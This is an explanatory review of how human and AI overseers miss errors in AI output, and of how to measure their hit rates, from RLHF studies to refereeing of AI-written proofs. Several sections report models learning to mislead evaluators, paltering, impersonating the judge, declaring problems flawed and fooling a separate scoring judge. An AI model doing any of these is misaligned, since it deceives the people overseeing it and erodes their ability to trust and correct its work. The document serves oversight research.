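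After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. Before training, its arguments sometimes started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

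### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and concluded that faults in the set-up may have caused much of the effect. On the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage, so they had no way to check whether an answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

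They then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%.

In a further run, they restored the problems with missing text but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the task, but it does not fully explain the original pattern, which Chandna and colleagues attribute "entirely" to it.

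They did not repeat the human evaluation either. A model that is right 72% of the time can still have become more convincing when it is wrong. In the worked example, accuracy rises while the remaining errors get harder to catch. To check whether that happened here, they would have to show people the repaired model's wrong answers.

They also did not retrain the programming model. Their code for that experiment cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code. Still, most descriptions were complete, and they said openly that the two-test reward imitated hurried human checking. The programming result therefore seems the sounder of the two, although it comes from only ten evaluators.

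The original authors replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They had not told the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They also noted that popular training software commonly truncates text. They stood by their conclusion but accepted that people could disagree about where "unintended" deception begins. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented the training as standard.

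Both sides agree that optimising for human feedback rewards misleading people. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' ratings. The reading results are better evidence about training on a reward that contains almost no information about the truth. Such a reward would be a bug in an ordinary training run, but it resembles the feedback of an overseer who cannot follow the answers.

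*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators. On one benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and *paltered* more often, meaning it misled with statements that were literally true. These measures describe the answers and do not show whether overseers became worse at spotting errors.

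### Training against a weaker model

An experiment at Google DeepMind avoids the problem of missing information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the overseer and keeping it fixed throughout training. The overseer saw each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of votes in favour became the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

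The reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell. The overseer's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which in the notation used here is

MCC = (*H* − *F*) × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*r*(1 − *r*))]

where *r* is the share of all answers that the overseer rejects. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for uninformative ones. A falling MCC does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong, although Kenton and colleagues use it to define reward hacking. In the worked example it drops from 0.64 to 0.34 while the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 91%. The fall in accuracy is the clearer sign that the model had begun to exploit the overseer.

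A wrong answer can be a near-miss for the overseer used in training even when it would not fool a person, and the model learned to give some answers of this kind. It inserted text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions did this. It also declared problems flawed and relied on shortcuts. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

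The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The statistical advantage of comparison, described earlier, depends on wrong answers usually looking worse than right ones, and training against the judge makes that less likely.

Adding a critic worked better. A copy of the model argued against each solution and was rewarded with the share of votes the solution lost. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level, compared with 77.3% from training directly on the right answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every dispute by writing at length when it had no word limit.

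### When mistaken verdicts spread

Overseers always make some mistakes, and many of them do little lasting harm in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare training to natural selection among types of answer. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong answers, *p*, changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *J* = *H* − *F*. If the overseer rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones, *J* is positive and wrong answers die out, given enough time. If *J* is negative, they take over. Mistakes that fall at random among answers of each kind therefore slow learning but do not reverse it. When Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, learning did turn into decline as *J* passed zero.

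False alarms and false acceptances reduce *J* equally but affect training differently. A false alarm withholds reward from a correct answer. In the equation, this matters most late in training, when nearly every answer is correct. The share of wrong answers then shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, instead of 1/*t*² without false alarms. A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, which did more damage in the experiments. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, with *J* at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the mistakes were false alarms and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. It scored 20.8 with accurate rewards.

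The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. The danger is greater when acceptance depends on something the model can learn to produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such weaknesses in the checker for a simple task and found that neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted the outcome well. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" cut accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread through the model's answers, much like the near-misses in the worked example.

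A model can also learn to avoid a checker's false alarms. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, the model switched to Chinese. The switch is a nuisance, but the answers can still be right.

Training does not make every weakness in an overseer worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes in software tests that accept some faulty programs, with its main analysis fixed in advance. The share of false acceptances stayed flat in two of the three families tested and drifted down in the third. This is probably because correct programs also pass weak tests, so faulty programs gain no advantage over them. However, the average does not show that close to half of the reward for programs that should have failed went to real bugs, which clustered in particular tasks.

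### Errors left after review

Human review selects errors too, whoever made them, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers accepted. If a model was trained on human approval, training has already selected its errors in this way before a reviewer sees its work. With the acceptance rates in the worked example, near-misses make up 91% of the errors left after review alone, and 99% after a round of training followed by review.

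Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research, and give further reasons why these systems' errors may be harder to find than human ones. AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. One example is naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce research so quickly that reviewers have less time for each piece.

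In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues fear that an error in an assessment that a powerful AI system is safe to deploy will not be exposed in time, because deploying the system could itself be the experiment that exposes it.

This argument is a prediction rather than a measurement, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch. The part about selection also assumes that reviewers have the same blind spots as whatever supplied the reward. That seems to have been true of the programmers in the 2024 experiment. Passing the two simplest tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). It would not be true for solutions that impersonate the judge, because a human reviewer would notice them at once.

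### Testing with the current model's errors

An overseer's score on an old set of errors can overstate how well it handles a model trained against that overseer. In the worked example, a test built before training gives a hit rate of 72.5%. Applying that figure to the model after one round of training would predict that 6% of accepted answers are flawed, but the real share is 9%.

Training against an overseer can produce wrong answers that the overseer accepts. *Checking the Checkers* describes a medical model trained on marks that a weak judge gave using a checklist. Among the checklist points the judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend.

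Repairing an overseer by training it on known errors has the same limitation. In another experiment in the review, researchers trained judges to resist phrases that had fooled them. This sharply reduced false acceptances in later training, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Planted errors may be an equally poor substitute for errors shaped by training against an overseer. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF-trained model.

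Tests therefore need errors made by the model the overseer will judge, and *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both error rates on that model's own answers at the start and end of training. The reference labels have to come from something other than the overseer that supplied the reward, because that overseer would label the surviving errors as correct. Getting the labels from a different model may not be enough, since in one study in the review, a model trained against one judge also learned to fool the separate judge that was supposed to provide the true score.

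Such tests take more work as the model improves. When 9% of answers are flawed, specialists have to check about 1,100 to find 100 flawed ones, and at 2% they have to check 5,000. Checking only the answers the overseer rejects would save effort but miss the errors that matter, which are among those it accepts.

An old set of errors is still useful as a control. If the overseer's hit rate holds steady on the old errors but falls on the new ones, the new errors are harder for it to catch. If the rate falls on both, the overseer has probably changed, perhaps because someone altered its instructions or because human reviewers have become less careful.

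## Errors that passed review in real work

Researchers running an experiment know which answers are flawed before the overseer sees them, whereas an approved error in real work stays hidden until somebody checks again. Rechecking published papers and AI-written proofs shows what kinds of error reviewers miss, but not what share of errors they catch.

### Errors in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built an error checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers that peer reviewers at three leading AI venues had accepted. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that contradicts a table. One model listed suspected mistakes and a second removed those it classified as false positives. That left an average of 4.66 suspected mistakes per paper, with at least one in 99.2% of papers.

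The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 as mistakes, so the checker's *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was 83.2%. Precision may differ on ordinary papers, because the researchers chose the 60 from papers with at least one potentially serious flag. They judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes could change a result or seriously confuse a reader.

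One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Another contained a near-miss of the same kind as the three-line proof about multiples of 3. Its theorem was that a method for turning graphs into numbers never gives two different graphs the same output. The proof assumed that if two outputs match, the graphs must have the same end nodes with the same values. That does not follow, because the method pools the values without recording which node each came from.

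To see how much the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60.0% of them. These figures give a rough estimate of the real number of mistakes per paper:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.600 ≈ 6.5

The estimate assumes that the precision holds for all 2,500 papers and that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. If natural mistakes are harder to find, the true number is higher.

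Flagged mistakes in papers from NeurIPS, one of the three venues, rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Submissions may have contained more errors, reviewers may have missed a larger share of them, or both, so the rise does not show that reviewers became less careful.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The AI reviewers read the same manuscript versions that the human reviewers first saw, and each could make up to five criticisms. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review for each paper.

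| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

These percentages are also precisions, so a reviewer could score 100% by making one good point and missing everything else.

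About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer of the paper had raised. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, and 48% as correct, significant and well supported. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms each, so every two reviews produced about one substantial point that no human reviewer had raised. Some of those reviewers may have noticed the problem and decided not to mention it, and not every criticism identifies an error.

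The ratings are also less reliable than they appear. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but most ratings were positive, so they would often have agreed by chance. The published kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.28. If both scientists were equally strict, this means that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

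### AI proofs that first looked correct

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten research questions that they had answered but not published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February so that AI systems could try the questions first. OpenAI posted its model's attempts on 14 February. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited expert feedback and listed six solutions, including the one to problem 2, as having a high chance of being correct.

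Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already pointed to potential holes in at least one of the six. By 20 February, OpenAI had changed its mind about problem 2, which *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes to the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians. The correction took at most six days, under unusually good conditions. There were only ten problems, the attempts were public, and specialists had just published the right answers.

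OpenAI did not describe the error. The official commentary discusses a different attempt at the same problem, from a trial of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The problem is to determine whether one function can make a certain integral finite and non-zero across a family of cases. Some trial answers used a different function for each case, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. The best one used a suitable function and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a simpler integral is not zero, but then relied on a "standard" result that is never true.

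Paul Nelson, who set the problem, could see that this strategy was bound to fail, so he looked for the first claim that was too strong. Mohammed Abouzaid did much the same with problem 8, about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The AI proofs adjusted the surface near each corner and edge but included nothing on whether the adjustments were compatible, so he knew there had to be a gap. In one proof he found it only after a careful reading. Someone without that knowledge would have had to test every line.

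Nobody formally graded the first batch. For a second batch of ten problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 AI solutions. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seventeen solutions passed, five of them essentially flawless and twelve needing minor revisions. The other 22 failed, but several were openly incomplete and would not have deceived anyone.

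The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest step. One solution to a problem about a random process, presented as complete, cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. That difference was the problem's central difficulty, and the editors considered the error "subtle for a non-expert to isolate". Another solution cited an earlier paper for a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the hardest step and check any source cited there.

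Larger releases are harder to vet. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October and withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours. Those three are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the share that contain errors could be far higher.

Cases like these cannot give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many approved errors remain undiscovered. Suppose reviewers reject 80 flawed answers and three approved errors later come to light. The hit rate appears to be 80/83, or 96%. If another 77 approved errors remain undiscovered, the true rate is 80/160, or 50%. The discovered errors are also unlikely to be typical, since people look harder at famous problems than at routine work.

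### Hiding known errors in live work

Airports face the same difficulty, because nobody knows how many weapons get past X-ray screeners. Some airports use software that occasionally adds a weapon's image to the scan of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Managers know how many images the software has added, so they can calculate what share screeners catch under ordinary working conditions. The trials with journal referees also used planted errors, but those referees knew they were taking part in a study.

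A company could do the same with AI answers. Suppose its reviewers judge 5,000 answers in a year, and the company slips in another 100 with known flaws. The reviewers reject 60% of the planted answers, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. They also reject some ordinary answers, and specialists confirm that 90 of these are flawed. If the reviewers catch ordinary flaws at the same rate as planted ones, there were 90/0.6 = 150 flawed ordinary answers, and they approved 60 of them. With a catch rate anywhere from 50% to 70%, the number approved would be between about 39 and 90.

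This calculation depends on the planted errors being as hard to catch as the ordinary ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of ordinary flaws, they approved 135 flawed answers instead of 60. The difference in difficulty could be large for an AI trained on human approval, because that training favours errors that people miss. Reusing real errors that were discovered late would make the test more realistic. The company's system must also withdraw each planted error as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, so that it never reaches a customer.

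The false-alarm rate is easier to measure. Every false alarm is among the rejected answers, and specialists can re-examine those.

Testing people during normal work also matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. One cause is that when targets are rare, most suspicious-looking items turn out to be harmless, so people come to need more evidence before they report one. They may also stop searching sooner, which makes them less likely to see the target at all.

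A test in which half the answers are flawed can therefore overstate how many flaws an overseer will catch in ordinary work. The earlier overseer, with a *d*′ of 2 and the best threshold when misses and false alarms are equally bad, catches 84% of flaws when half the answers are flawed, but 32% when only 5% are. Someone who applied the test result to 1,000 ordinary answers, 50 of them flawed, would expect 8 flawed answers to get through, but 34 would.

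None of the experiments on human overseers described earlier varied the share of flawed answers, so we don't know how large this effect is when people review AI work. A direct test would give two groups the same flawed answers, mixed with many correct answers for one group and few for the other. Hidden errors avoid most of the problem because they barely change how common flaws are. In the example above, the 100 planted answers raise the flawed share from 3% to about 5%.

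### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For errors, the estimate is

total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B is equally likely to find any error, whether or not A found it, B's 24 errors are also 60% of the total, which must be 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so four remain.

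Now suppose the work contains another 40 errors that neither reviewer can see. Both lists and the estimate stay the same, so no one could tell from the lists that 44 errors remain instead of four.

The estimate can also be too high. If each reviewer in the original example raises six false flags that the other does not, and nobody removes them, the estimate rises from 40 to 60. Reviewers with different specialities can also inflate it, because one who checks the mathematics and one who checks the citations will seldom find the same error, even when there are few errors to find.

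Shared blind spots are the greater worry with AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time when both reviewers were AIs, and about 3% of the time when both were human. Shorter lists explain some of the difference, since AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8. With lists that short, the AI figure would have been about 6% if two AI reviewers had shared points as often as two people did.

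All three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers made, although anyone who applied the overlap formula to two such AI reviews would conclude that little was left to find. The limit of five criticisms per AI review explains part of this gap, but for 83% of the human criticisms, the AI reviewers had commented on the same part of the paper, often with a different complaint. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer overlapped only slightly more than two humans did (about 5% of pairs), so this method would work better with a person and a model than with two models.

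### When a program checks the proof

If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the rules, so there is no need to estimate how many errors in the steps were missed. On 23 and 24 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, each with a Lean version. The problem had been open since 1979 and is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The result means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate certain polynomials.

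Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper was 70 pages long and its Lean version about 73,000 lines. No human mathematician had checked the proof when it appeared. People would have had to search all of an ordinary proof of that length for a gap, but Lean had already checked every step of this one.

People still have to judge whether the formal theorem is the one they wanted. Lean cannot check whether the code leaves out one of the paper's assumptions or changes a definition, according to the Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). The theorem about multiples of 3 shows how this can go wrong, because Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these statements.

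| Formal statement about a positive integer *n* | Is it the intended theorem? |
|---|---|
| If 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n* | Yes |
| If 9 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n* | No, because it assumes more |
| If 3 divides both *n*² and *n*² + 1, then 3 divides *n* | No, because no number meets the assumption |

All three statements are true, but the last two are near-misses in what they state, even if their proofs are sound. An overseer can catch them by reading the statements and the definitions they rely on, without reading the proofs. Having two separately written versions also helps. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Specialists can compare the two formal statements, although similar models might misread a definition in the same way.

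In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced, so the stronger result depends on the written argument. Anthropic's paper states that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one. That comparison therefore has the same weakness as a panel of similar overseers.

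In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. They distinguish proving a theorem in Lean from faithfully translating a written proof into Lean. If the formal statement is right, any proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem, even if the written argument is wrong. The mismatch does not make the theorem false, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument still has to check it.

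Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This does not stop a specialist from reading a single theorem and its definitions and deciding whether the Lean version matches.
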